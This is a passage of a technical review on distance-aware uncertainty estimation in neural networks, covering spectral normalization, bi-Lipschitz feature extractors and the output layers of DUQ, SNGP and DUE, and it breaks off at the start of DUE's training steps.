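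Distance can also be a poor guide to which answers the data leave undetermined. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained models on the function sin(x² + y²) with points between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin, then tested them between 2.2 and 4 units. The sine function repeats every 2π, so a distant query can have the same answer as a point in the training range. At a radius of 3, x² + y² is 9, and subtracting 2π gives 2.72, which is inside the training range of 1 to 4.84. At a radius of 2.5, the result is −0.03, which is outside it. By this test, the training data and the repetition rule together determined the answers to 56.3% of the distant queries. Those queries were farther from the nearest training point on average (1.16 units) than the rest (0.82 units).

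However, only a model that has found the rule can benefit from it. An ensemble of six networks had an error of 4.43 on the queries with determined answers and 4.21 on the others, although the function stays between −1 and 1, so high uncertainty was appropriate for those networks on both groups. The example shows that a query far from the data can still be answerable, but it doesn't undermine distance as a warning for models that only fit the training region.

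### The problem with average distance

A more basic problem is that the definition uses average distance, which can make an empty region count as nearer to the training data than the training points themselves. Suppose the training points are spread evenly around a circle of radius r, with nothing inside it. The centre is r from every training point, so its average distance is r. A training point on the circle is close to its neighbours but up to 2r from points on the far side, and its average distance is 4r/π, or about 1.27r.

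The 2020 version uses the average squared distance, which has the same flaw. For straight-line distance, this average equals the squared distance from x to the mean of the training data, plus a constant, so it does not reflect the shape of the data. If the training data form two separate clusters of equal size, the empty midpoint between them gets the lowest value.

Both versions of the paper name a Gaussian process with a radial basis function kernel as a classic distance-aware model. Its variance avoids the problem because it falls only near individual training points, and distant points have almost no effect on it. If the circle's radius is three times the distance over which the kernel decays, the variance is above 99% of its maximum at the centre and close to zero on the circle. This behaviour is sensible, but it violates the definition of distance awareness because uncertainty is higher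 at the centre, where the average distance to the training points is lower.

A better definition measures distance to the nearest training point, as *Draining Fictitious Knots* (Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman, 2026) does. This distance is 0 on the circle and r at its centre. The paper also proposes a test called sampled distance-awareness, which measures the share of sampled test points at which uncertainty does not fall as one moves directly away from the nearest training point.

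DAREK, a method that computes error bounds for networks built from splines (smooth piecewise polynomials), scored about 85% on the test. It treats each input coordinate separately, so with training points at (−1, 0) and (1, 2), its bound on the interpolation error is also zero at (−1, 2) and (1, 0), where there are no data. A correction based on distance to the nearest training point raised the score to 98–99%, about the same as a Gaussian process. The test checks only the direction in which uncertainty changes, so a model whose uncertainty barely rises can still get a perfect score.

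Nearest distance also has a weakness, because a single stray training image makes everything around it count as familiar. Researchers often use the idea of distance awareness informally. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) requires only that variance be smallest near the training data and increase with distance. Its test uses three clusters of 200 points in a plane. SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), the method that Liu and colleagues built on their argument, passes this test.

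### Choosing a metric

All of these definitions also need a metric d_X, and the obvious choice for images, the straight-line distance between pixel values, often doesn't match what people consider similar. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with values from 0 to 1, brightening every value by 0.1 moves the image 5.5 units. Changing every value in an 8-by-8 patch by 0.4 also moves it 5.5 units, but that could be enough to replace an animal's head. In text, adding the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

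To sketch a meaningful metric, Liu and colleagues describe each input by attributes, such as the objects in an image, its colours and the camera angle, and define d_X as a weighted combination of the differences in each attribute. An expert would choose the weights, so the metric depends on the task. A network receives only pixels and has no direct access to these attributes.

Their main reply is that preserving pixel distance still gives some protection. Suppose the feature extractor is bi-Lipschitz, so the ratio of feature distance to pixel distance has a lower and an upper limit. If the meaningful distance between two inputs is ρ times their pixel distance, the ratio of feature distance to meaningful distance has the same limits divided by ρ. As long as ρ is positive and finite, the lower limit stays above zero and the upper limit stays finite.

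This guarantee can be very loose. If the extractor multiplies pixel distances by between 0.5 and 2, and ρ ranges from 0.01 to 10 across pairs of images, the feature distance could be anywhere from 0.05 to 200 times the meaningful distance. A novel object could then be closer to a training image in feature space than a brightened copy of that image is.

Fortuin, Collier and colleagues (2021) reply in *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* that the network can learn a feature space with more meaningful distances, and that training encourages this because it improves predictions. But training for better predictions also leads to feature collapse, so it can't be relied on to produce a good metric for novel inputs.

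Liu and colleagues note that data augmentation gives a network outside knowledge about which changes don't matter, whereas a bi-Lipschitz constraint treats all directions alike. When they trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with the augmentation method AugMix, its AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.893 to 0.923, above that of their ensemble of ten ordinary networks. This is consistent with a better metric improving detection, although augmentation could also help in other ways. Augmentation can also contribute to feature collapse, because the network may learn to ignore the only difference that marks an input as novel.

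### When the worst case is too pessimistic

The uniform prediction is best against an adversary, but most novel inputs aren't adversarial. Fortuin and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs of cats and dogs that receives a cartoon cat or dog. They count the cartoon as out-of-distribution because the process that produced the training photographs could not have produced it, but "cat" or "dog" is still the correct answer. A uniform prediction would discard whatever the network can recognise in the cartoon.

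On corrupted images, a uniform prediction can score much worse than the network's own predictions. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the 2022 experiments correctly classified 79% of test images corrupted by blur, noise and other changes. Even if it had assigned probability 1 to every answer it gave, its average Brier score would have been 0.21 × 2 = 0.42, less than half the 0.9 of a uniform prediction. The theory doesn't specify how much corruption takes an image outside the training domain, so it can't determine when a uniform prediction should replace the network's own.

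Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the uniform prediction is conservative. They assume that nature is adversarial and that the classes are clearly distinct in meaning. They defend this approach with the example of a cancer model, where the true answer could be a different type of cancer that needs completely different treatment. But they accept that a non-uniform prediction is sensible when a novel class resembles a known one, as CIFAR-100's pickup trucks do, and they leave such cases outside their analysis.

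Grünwald and Dawid's theorem can handle these cases if something is known about the novel inputs. Suppose that "truck" is the correct answer for at least half of a group of unfamiliar images. This limits the possible label distributions, so the best prediction is 0.5 for "truck" with the rest split evenly among the other classes. Its worst expected score is 0.72, compared with 0.9 for the uniform prediction. But such information is rarely available for inputs the network has never seen.

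Which distance to measure also depends on how the network will be used. Liu and colleagues recommend distance from the decision boundary when test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data and the aim is to find ambiguous ones. They recommend distance from the training data for safety-critical systems whose inputs are likely to change, and suggest that a single score can combine the two.

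## Can training make a network preserve distances?

Distances between features can measure how far an input is from the training data only if they reflect distances between inputs. Many single-pass methods therefore constrain the feature extractor h during training. A short proof shows that the right constraint rules out feature collapse, but image networks violate the proof's assumptions in several ways.

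### The bi-Lipschitz condition

The feature extractor is bi-Lipschitz if there are constants L₁ and L₂, with 0 < L₁ ≤ L₂, such that every pair of inputs x and x′ satisfies

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

In practice, d is nearly always pixel distance, despite its poor match with meaning.

The lower bound provides sensitivity, so different inputs keep different features. If L₁ = 0.5, two inputs 8 units apart have features at least 4 units apart. The upper bound provides smoothness, so small changes to the input cause only small changes to the features. Without the upper bound, a little noise could move a familiar image far from the training features and make it look novel.

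A network can meet the condition and still come close to collapse. The earlier example of partial collapse, h(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, 0.001·x₂), meets it with L₁ = 0.001 and L₂ = 1. The ratio L₂/L₁ is a better guide. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (Kinoshita and Toyoizumi, 2024) calls this ratio the distortion. It is 1,000 in this example and 1 for a map that multiplies all distances by the same number.

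### The gradient penalty

One way to encourage the condition is to add a term to the training loss. DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), a method from 2020, does this with a two-sided gradient penalty. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) give its general form in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*:

λ · (‖J(x)‖ − 1)²

J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input value. Its norm here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The penalty grows as the norm moves away from 1 in either direction, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the classification loss.

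The penalty can miss a collapsed direction because it summarises all directions in one number. For example, the extractor h(x₁, x₂) = x₁ discards x₂ completely, but its Jacobian is (1, 0), which has a norm of exactly 1, so the penalty is zero. The penalty also applies only at the inputs used in training, and even there it can stay above zero if that lowers the classification loss.

The penalty also requires much more computation, because each training step has to differentiate through the Jacobian. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of van Amersfoort and colleagues, DUQ took 3.5 times as long as an ordinary Wide ResNet and reached an accuracy of 94.9%, compared with 96.2%. Postels and colleagues found DUQ's training unstable. Their DUQ version of a ResNet-18 classified 77.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 84.5% for the ordinary network. DUQ also has an unusual output layer, so the penalty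 may not account for all of these losses.

### Spectral normalization

SNGP and several later methods constrain the weights directly. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a constant vector and applies an activation function such as the ReLU. The ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so the layer stretches distances by at most the spectral norm of W, which is the greatest factor by which W lengthens any vector. The spectral norm equals the largest singular value of W.

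Computing the spectral norm exactly at every training step would be slow, so spectral normalization estimates it by power iteration:

1. Start with a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute Wv and divide it by its length to get u.
3. Compute Wᵀu. Its length is the estimate λ̂, and dividing by that length gives a new v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a better estimate.

Each round turns v towards the direction that W stretches most. Suppose W triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, so its spectral norm is 3. If v starts with two equal coordinates, the first round gives an estimate of 2.86 and the second gives 2.998.

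The method then compares the estimate with a chosen bound c. Liu and colleagues use the rule

W ← c · W / λ̂ if λ̂ > c; otherwise leave W unchanged

With c = 0.95 and the first estimate of 2.86, the rule multiplies W by 0.33, and the true norm falls from 3 to 0.995. This is slightly above c because the estimate was slightly too low. Implementations usually run one round per training step and keep v for the next step. The estimate keeps improving because the weights change little between steps, and Liu and colleagues found that one round per step was enough.

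Spectral normalization limits how much a layer can stretch distances, but not how much it can shrink them. A matrix of zeros satisfies any bound c, yet it maps every input to the same point. The lower bound on distances has to come from the network's architecture.

### Why a residual block cannot merge two inputs

A residual block adds its input to the output of a few layers, called the residual branch. It computes f(x) = x + g(x), where g is the branch. Suppose g has Lipschitz constant a, which means that its outputs for two inputs differ by at most a times the distance between the inputs. If a is below 1, the block cannot merge two inputs. The proof has three steps:

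1. The difference between the outputs is f(x) − f(x′) = (x − x′) + (g(x) − g(x′)).
2. Adding a vector can shorten another by at most its own length, so ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖.
3. The last term is at most a · ‖x − x′‖, so ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − a) · ‖x − x′‖.

If x and x′ differ, the right-hand side is positive, so their outputs differ too. The same reasoning gives an upper bound of (1 + a) · ‖x − x′‖.

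To merge two inputs, g would have to cancel the whole difference between them, but it can cancel at most a fraction a. With a = 0.5, g can remove at most 4 of the 8 units between (1, 8) and (1, 0). To discard x₂ entirely, g would have to compute (0, −x₂), which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. But a = 0.999 would allow g to compute (0, −0.999·x₂), which leaves the nearly collapsed features (x₁, 0.001·x₂).

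The bounds multiply when blocks are stacked. For n blocks, L₁ = (1 − a)ⁿ and L₂ = (1 + a)ⁿ. The 28-layer Wide ResNet in many of these experiments has 12 blocks, which gives:

| a | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 130 |
| 0.95 | 0.0000000000000002 | 3,000 |

At a = 0.5, two inputs 8 units apart could end up anywhere from 0.002 to 1,000 units apart. At a = 0.95, the lower bound is so small that rounding errors could erase the difference between two inputs. A real network would reach these limits only if every block shrank or stretched the same difference as much as it could, but neither the constraint nor the classification loss rules this out.

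A small a gives a meaningful guarantee, but it keeps each block close to copying its input. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi note that even when a is just below 1, a stack of such blocks cannot represent some functions, such as y = −x. In one dimension, this is because x + g(x) always increases with x when a is below 1, and a chain of increasing functions is also increasing.

### Reversible networks

The proof requires each block's input and output to have the same number of dimensions. Reversible networks keep this number fixed throughout, so the guarantee covers the whole feature extractor. If a is below 1, one can also recover a block's input x from its output y by starting with any guess for x and repeatedly replacing it with y − g(x). Each repetition multiplies the error by at most a.

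Reversibility alone doesn't prevent partial collapse. Mapping (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, 0.001·x₂) is reversible, but it shrinks differences in x₂ by a factor of 1,000. A reversible network also needs as many features at every stage as the input has values. For a CIFAR-10 image that is 3,072, while the Wide ResNet ends with 640. Van Amersfoort and colleagues say that reversible networks use considerably more memory and can be hard to train. They chose spectral normalization with residual connections instead, as did Liu and colleagues.

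### Where the guarantee fails

That choice gives up the guarantee, because the Wide ResNet reduces the number of dimensions. In *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove that no function from n dimensions to fewer than n can be bi-Lipschitz. A bi-Lipschitz function is continuous and never maps two different points to the same point, and a theorem in topology shows that no such function can reduce the number of dimensions.

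The difference in dimension also gives a way to find distinct images with nearly identical features. With 3,072 input dimensions and 640 features, every image has at least 2,432 independent directions in which a tiny step barely changes the features. A step of length ε in such a direction changes them by about ε², so 1/ε of these steps, taken without doubling back, move the image about 1 unit but change the features by only about ε. Smaller steps make this change as small as one likes.

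The theorem concerns all possible pixel combinations, most of which look like noise. If natural images occupy a much smaller set with fewer dimensions, a network could still preserve distances among them, but the training constraint does not ensure this.

The bounds researchers use are also too loose for the proof. Liu and colleagues set c between 0.95 and 1 for fully connected layers but used c = 6 for their Wide ResNet, and van Amersfoort and colleagues used c = 3. When a is above 1, 1 − a is negative, so the proof no longer guarantees that the block preserves distances. The branch of a Wide ResNet block contains two convolutions (layers that apply the same small filter at every position), so with c = 6 they can together stretch distances by a factor of up to 36.

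Both groups recommend the smallest c that doesn't reduce accuracy much. In Smith and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.5% with the stricter bound of c = 0.9, 95.8% with c = 3 and 95.5% with no bound.

Even the chosen bound is only approximate for most convolutions. Power iteration works as described for fully connected layers and for convolutions with 1×1 filters. For larger filters, van Amersfoort and colleagues use a method that takes less computation but can underestimate the norm. If the estimate is 2 and the true norm is 3, rescaling to c = 0.95 leaves a true norm of 1.43. Postels and colleagues say exact methods require a prohibitive amount of computation.

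Batch normalization can also stretch distances. It subtracts each channel's mean, divides by the standard deviation and multiplies by a learned factor γ. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest ratio of |γ| to standard deviation across the channels. A channel with γ = 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 stretches differences tenfold. In 15 Wide ResNets trained without spectral normalization, van Amersfoort and colleagues found constants of up to about 12, and 95% of the channels had values above 1.

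SNGP leaves batch normalization layers unconstrained, so a branch containing a convolution with a norm of 0.95 can still stretch distances more than elevenfold. Van Amersfoort and colleagues extended spectral normalization to these layers by rescaling γ. This puts an upper bound on how much the whole network can stretch distances, but with c = 3 it gives no lower bound. They acknowledge that the downsampling layers are not bi-Lipschitz and that their method's uncertainty comes with no guarantee.

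### What might survive downsampling

Smith and colleagues offer a different explanation for how these networks could avoid collapse. They argue that the networks roughly preserve distances between the low-frequency parts of images. Low frequencies are gradual changes across an image, such as large shapes and broad shading, while high frequencies are fine textures and sharp edges.

A downsampling convolution is equivalent to an ordinary convolution followed by dropping some of the pixels. Keeping every second pixel of a striped row 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 gives 1, 1, 1, the same as for a plain white row. Dropping pixels can make patterns that are too fine for the new grid look the same as coarser ones, but the coarser patterns survive if a blur removes the fine ones first. In a network that shrinks the image fourfold, only the lowest quarter of the frequencies survives.

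The rest of the argument is meant to show that residual blocks keep these low-frequency differences. A convolution can strengthen or weaken each frequency but can't turn one into another, and batch normalization multiplies all frequencies in a channel by the same factor, so only the ReLU mixes them. Smith and colleagues assume that the difference between two inputs is low-frequency dominant, meaning that the low band contains more of it than any other band of the same width. They argue that the ReLU cannot increase the low-frequency part of the difference. If so, the branch shrinks that part to at most a fraction a of its size, and the three-step proof applies to the low frequencies alone.

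The step about the ReLU is not correct in general, because it ignores that frequency components can cancel. A counterexample uses two rows of four pixels, (4, 4, 4, −1) and (0, 0, 0, 0), in a network that averages all four pixels at the end. The means differ by 2.75, which accounts for 62% of the squared difference between the rows, so the difference is low-frequency dominant. Now let g(x) = −(11/12)·ReLU(x), which has a Lipschitz constant below 1. The block x + g(x) turns the first row into (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, −1), whose mean is 0, and leaves the second at zero, so the two rows are identical after averaging.

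The case for low-frequency preservation therefore rests on the experiments. Smith and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. They used values of c from 0.9 to 9 and also trained networks without any bound. To fit the theory, they moved batch normalization out of the residual branches and added a blur before each downsampling step.

On CIFAR-10, low-frequency dominance held for 66% of the inputs and for 17% to 95% of the features inside the network, depending on the layer and the bound. But the theorem's conclusion held far more often than its assumption. Every branch shrank the low-frequency difference for every tested pair of CIFAR-10 images. The other datasets had exceptions when c was 3 or more. In the first block of the MNIST networks, the branch shrank the difference for only 55% to 69% of pairs.

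The CIFAR-10 result also held in the networks without spectral normalization, so ordinary training seems to produce the property by itself. This fits the finding that networks with a loose bound often violated the property early in training but later satisfied it. The test is fairly weak, since it checks only whether a branch shrinks the difference, not by how much. A branch that shrinks the difference to 99% of its size passes, but could still cancel nearly all of the low-frequency difference in its block.

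Smith and colleagues also searched for collisions directly. They started from a CIFAR-10 image and took many small random steps, removing from each step the part that would move the features further from their starting point. They did this with changes restricted to high or to low frequencies, and stopped when the image had moved about 4.5 units. The features moved as follows:

| Bound c | Feature change, high-frequency steps | Feature change, low-frequency steps |
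|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| None | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The tightest bound made collisions somewhat harder to find, although the networks' features may differ in overall scale. The bounds of 3 and 6 made little difference. Contrary to the theory, low-frequency changes moved the features less than high-frequency ones. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the search, which they say found images whose differences stop being mostly low-frequency inside the network. When they added a filter after every block to remove high frequencies, they could no longer find low-frequency collisions, but the filters greatly reduced accuracy.

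These collisions come from a deliberate search, while tests on pairs of natural images found few problems. The networks may therefore keep most natural images apart without any guarantee of doing so for unusual ones, which is a limitation for a method meant to detect unusual inputs.

### Networks that are bi-Lipschitz by design

Constraining each layer separately controls the whole network only loosely, because the layers rarely all stretch the same direction as much as they can. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi tried to fit the line y = 50x with a spectrally normalized network. In principle an upper bound of 50 should be enough, but the network fitted the line only when they allowed a bound of about 100.

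They propose a network, BLNN, that sets both bounds for the whole function with two numbers, α and β. It relies on convex functions, which are bowl-shaped. If the slope of a bowl changes by at least μ per unit of distance, two points 1 unit apart have slopes that differ by at least μ. The map from a point to its slope therefore has a lower bound of μ. BLNN uses this as follows:

1. A network G with restricted weights computes a convex function of a vector y.
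2. Adding ‖y‖² / (2β) gives a function F whose slope changes by at least 1/β per unit.
3. For an input x, an optimiser finds the y that maximises y · x − F(y). This is the point where the slope of F equals x.
4. The output is y + αx.

Step 3 reverses the map from points y to slopes x. Since the slope changes by at least 1/β per unit of y, y changes by at most β per unit of x. Adding αx then gives a function that changes by at least α and at most α + β per unit of x. For example, if G(y) = y²/2, α = 2 and β = 4, then F(y) = 5y²/8. Its slope is 5y/4, and setting this equal to x gives y = 0.8x. The output is 2.8x, which changes by 2.8 per unit of x, between the bounds of 2 and 6.

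BLNN controls the network's slope much more tightly than layer-by-layer methods do. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi trained networks to fit a function with a sudden jump, which should push the slope up to the limit they set. With a limit of 50, BLNN reached 99.9% of the limit, while a spectrally normalized network reached 32.5%. BiLipNet, another bi-Lipschitz network from 2024, combines many layers with known bounds. It reached 98% of a limit of 5 but only 6.8% of a limit of 50.

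In exchange for this precision, BLNN can represent only functions that are the slope of a convex function, which excludes even a simple rotation. It also has to solve an optimisation problem for every input, which Kinoshita and Toyoizumi say brings its computation to roughly ten times that of an ordinary network. The basic version has as many outputs as inputs. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi describe extensions that relax these limits, including a version that constrains only some of the input variables, but the theorem about reducing dimensions still applies to every design.

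They also tested BLNN on unfamiliar images by using it in place of the gradient penalty in DUQ. The networks learned to classify FashionMNIST and then had to detect the digits of MNIST and the letters of NotMNIST as unfamiliar. AUROC rose from 0.862 to 0.896 on MNIST and from 0.900 to 0.964 on NotMNIST, averaged over five runs. However, they set α = 0 and β = 3, so the guaranteed lower bound was zero and the improvement can't be credited to a guarantee against collapse. Small greyscale images are also a much easier case than photographs.

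### Keeping features informative instead

Another approach is to give the network an additional task that it can't do well if it discards too much of the input. This avoids having to choose a distance. Postels and colleagues call this group of methods "informative representations" and include reversible networks in it.

MIR (maximally informative representations) attaches a second network, a decoder, to one of the layers. The decoder reconstructs the input from the features, and its error is added to the training loss. In the running example, the feature h(x₁, x₂) = x₁ contains no information about x₂. If x₂ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the decoder does best by always predicting 0 for x₂, which gives a mean squared error of 1/3. Keeping x₂ in the features removes this error, so the new loss favors features that keep it.

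A decoder can perfectly reconstruct the input (x₁, x₂) from the features (x₁, 0.001·x₂) by multiplying the second feature by 1,000. A reconstruction loss therefore penalises total collapse but not necessarily partial collapse. It also measures error only on training inputs, so it doesn't directly control where the network maps novel inputs.

DCU (deep contrastive uncertainty) instead uses a contrastive loss based on SimCLR. This loss rewards the network for giving similar features to two altered copies of the same image and different features to different images. The network has to keep whatever distinguishes individual training images, even within a class. It also learns to ignore whatever the alterations change, so the choice of alterations matters. Postels and colleagues left DCU out of their experiments because it needs very large batches and long training.

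Postels and colleagues tested MIR, which scores inputs by feature density. With small networks trained on FashionMNIST, its AUROC on MNIST digits was 0.990, compared with 0.732 for softmax. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC on SVHN was 0.850, with a standard deviation of 0.060 across five runs, compared with 0.831 for softmax. Giving reconstruction more weight improved detection for the networks trained on MNIST but worsened it for those trained on colour images. They suspect that the density model is at fault, since such models have difficulty telling CIFAR-10 from SVHN and may have the same difficulty when the features store more of the image.

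## How does an output layer turn feature distance into uncertainty?

A softmax layer does not measure how far an input's features lie from the training features. Three replacements from 2020 and 2021 account for this distance. DUQ measures the distance to one stored centre per class, while SNGP and DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation) use different approximations of a Gaussian process.

### Distance to a class centre in DUQ

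DUQ comes from van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. It stores a vector e_c for each class c, called a centroid. It multiplies an input's features by a matrix W_c that belongs to the class and computes the score

s_c = exp(−‖W_c h(x) − e_c‖² / (2nℓ²))

Here n is the number of coordinates in the centroid and ℓ is a length scale chosen in advance. If r is the root-mean-square difference per coordinate and ℓ = 1, the score is 1 at r = 0, 0.61 at r = 1 and 0.011 at r = 3. DUQ predicts the class with the highest score and uses that score as its certainty.

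Unlike softmax probabilities, the scores don't have to add up to 1, so they can all be low. An input at distances 3, 3.2 and 4 from three centroids scores 0.011, 0.006 and 0.0003, which indicates that no class fits.

Training treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The loss is −ln s_c for the correct class plus −ln(1 − s_c) for every other class. Minimising this loss moves each training image's features towards the correct class's centroid and away from the others.

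The centroids follow the features through a moving average. For each class, DUQ keeps a running count N_c and a running sum m_c, and updates them after every batch:

N_c ← γN_c + (1 − γ) · (number of class c examples in the batch)

m_c ← γm_c + (1 − γ) · (sum of W_c h(x) over those examples)

e_c = m_c / N_c

The momentum γ is usually between 0.99 and 0.999. Suppose a one-dimensional centroid has N_c = 10 and m_c = 20, so e_c = 2. With γ = 0.99, a batch of ten examples at 3 gives N_c = 10 and m_c = 20.1, which moves the centroid only to 2.01. Similar networks from the 1990s were hard to train, partly because their centroids were unstable, and this slow update fixes that problem.

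The matrices W_c can remove a feature for one class and keep it for another, so h is less likely to discard it. But the matrices can also cause collapse. In the running example, if both classes' matrices drop x₂, the inputs (1, 8) and (1, 0) get the same scores even when h maps them to different features. DUQ's gradient penalty applies to the sum of the scores, so it constrains W_c as well as h, but the scores can still be insensitive to changes in some input direction.

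Ignoring x₂ can be right. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that a network should warn about an extreme value if x₂ is a medical measurement, but not if it is the temperature on a distant planet. The network can't learn which case applies from the labels alone.

Using one matrix per class also makes the layer very large when there are many classes. With 2,048 features, 512 coordinates per centroid and 1,000 classes, the matrices would contain about a billion weights. Liu and colleagues replaced this layer with a Gaussian process when they tested DUQ, because networks with this layer are difficult to train with many classes.

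### Variance in a Gaussian process

DUQ's score depends on the distance to a centroid but not on how many training examples lie nearby. The variance of a Gaussian process depends on both. Let the similarity of two feature vectors at distance d be exp(−d²/2), let k* be the list of similarities between a new input and the training points, and let K and σ² be the similarity matrix and noise variance defined earlier. The variance at the new input is

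v(x) = 1 − k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k*

With one training point at feature distance d and σ² = 0.1, the uncertainty reduces to 1 − exp(−d²)/1.1. It is 0.09 at d = 0, 0.67 at d = 1 and nearly 1 at d = 3. If h maps a novel input to the same features as the training point, that input also gets 0.09.

Adding training data reduces the variance only near that data. With 100 training points at the same location, the variance there falls to 0.001, but at d = 3 it is still above 0.999.

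The length scale ℓ determines which feature vectors count as nearby. In the general kernel, exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), two feature vectors 10 units apart have a similarity of about 2 × 10⁻²² if ℓ = 1 and 0.88 if ℓ = 20. If ℓ is too short, every test image looks novel, and if it is too long, none does. Spectral normalization doesn't solve this, because it limits how much distances can grow but doesn't set their typical size.

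The exact formula is impractical for large datasets. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, K has 2.5 billion entries, and inverting it takes on the order of 10¹⁴ operations. K also changes whenever training changes h. The formula assumes Gaussian noise too, so it applies to regression but not directly to class labels. SNGP and DUE need approximations for both problems.

### Random Fourier features in SNGP

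SNGP approximates the kernel with D cosine functions of the features:

φ_j(h) = √(2/D) · cos(w_j · h + b_j)

It draws each entry of w_j from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each b_j uniformly between 0 and 2π. These numbers stay fixed during training. The resulting φ_j are called random Fourier features.

The approximation follows from a trigonometric identity. For two feature vectors h and h′,

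2 cos(w·h + b) cos(w·h′ + b) = cos(w·(h − h′)) + cos(w·(h + h′) + 2b)

The last term averages to zero over random b, and the term before it averages to exp(−d²/2), the kernel, over random w. The product φ(h)·φ(h′) is an average over D random draws, so it comes close to the kernel when D is large. Liu and colleagues use D = 1,024, which gives a typical error of about 0.03 for distant points.

The spread of w sets the length scale. *probly* (2026), a paper on a software library for uncertainty methods, uses a standard deviation of 1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 (ℓ = 20) for ImageNet. It also uses 1,024 random features and a spectral norm bound of 6, which are close to the 2022 settings.

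The logit for each class is now φ(h)·β, a weighted sum of the cosines. SNGP needs to know how uncertain the weights β are, and it estimates this with a Laplace approximation. This is a normal distribution centred on the trained weights, and it is narrow in directions where the loss curves sharply. For two classes, training works as follows:

1. Draw w_j and b_j and freeze them.
2. Train h and β together on the cross-entropy loss, with a penalty on large β and with spectral normalization.
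3. In the final pass through the data, start with the matrix P = τI, where τ sets the strength of the prior. For each training example, add p(1 − p)φφᵀ, where p is the predicted probability.
4. Invert P to get the covariance matrix Σ of the weights.

Strictly, h should not change during step 3. Liu and colleagues found that letting it continue to train made no significant difference.

To make a prediction, SNGP does the following:

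1. Run the network once to get h(x), then compute φ.
2. Compute the mean logit, m = φ·β.
3. Compute its variance, v = φᵀΣφ.
4. Average the class probability over a normal distribution with mean m and variance v.

P has 1,024 rows and columns however many training images there are, so SNGP avoids the huge matrix of the exact method.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), SNGP's variance depends on how hard the training examples are, as well as on how many there are and how close they are. The factor is 0.25 for an ambiguous example with p = 0.5, but only 0.0099 for a clear one with p = 0.99. With τ = 1, 100 ambiguous examples at the same location reduce the variance there to 0.04, while 100 clear ones reduce it only to 0.50.

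### From logits to confidence

The average in the last prediction step has no exact formula. One option is to draw random logits and average the resulting probabilities, as *probly* does with 100 samples. The network still runs only once, because only the logits are random. Liu and colleagues found that a mean-field approximation performed similarly, and they used it in their experiments:

p = softmax(m / √(1 + πv/8))

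Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025) explain where the π/8 comes from in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*. With two classes, softmax becomes the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−m)). This S-shaped curve is close to the cumulative normal curve when the latter is rescaled to have the same slope at zero. The average of the cumulative normal curve over a normal distribution does have an exact formula, and the rescaling introduces π/8 into it.

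Variance alone has little effect on confidence. With two classes and a logit of 4, raising the variance v from 0 to 1 lowers the confidence only from 0.982 to 0.967. Lowering it to 0.6 would require a v of about 245.

Most of the drop far from the data must therefore come from the mean. SNGP's prior has a mean of zero, and the predicted mean is a weighted sum of similarities to the training points, so it fades as those similarities do. Suppose a single training point produces a logit of 4 at its own location, with the variances from the earlier example:

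| Feature distance | Variance | Mean logit | Confidence from the mean alone | Confidence with variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 4.00 | 0.982 | 0.981 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.43 | 0.919 | 0.897 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.632 | 0.613 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.511 | 0.509 |

At every distance, the variance changes the confidence by about 0.02 or less. A larger kernel amplitude would give the variance more influence. For example, with an amplitude of 10, a logit of 4 far from the data would give a confidence of 0.86. Liu and colleagues choose the amplitude that best fits held-out familiar data, and report that the amplitude generally has little effect on out-of-distribution detection.

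The approximation is less accurate with many classes. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore replace softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class and divide the results by their sum. An accurate formula then gives each sigmoid's average without sampling. On ImageNet, with a Laplace approximation of an ordinary output layer, the formula gave an ECE of 0.010, compared with 0.015 for 1,000 random samples from the same model.

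Detection barely changed across three ways of computing uncertainty from that model, with AUROCs between 0.632 and 0.639 for distinguishing mildly corrupted ImageNet photographs from clean ones. This is a hard test, because the corrupted photographs still show familiar classes. But the result suggests that a more accurate average improves calibration more than detection.

### Inducing points in DUE

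DUE keeps the kernel and instead replaces the training set with a small number of inducing points. These are learned locations in feature space, each with a learned normal distribution for the value of the function there. With one inducing point at distance d, whose value has variance q, the variance at a new input is

v = 1 − exp(−d²) + q · exp(−d²)

The first two terms are the uncertainty that would remain if the value at the inducing point were known exactly. The last term comes from uncertainty about that value. With q = 0.01, v is 0.01 at d = 0, 0.64 at d = 1 and nearly 1 at d = 3.

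In their 2021 paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues train DUE as follows:

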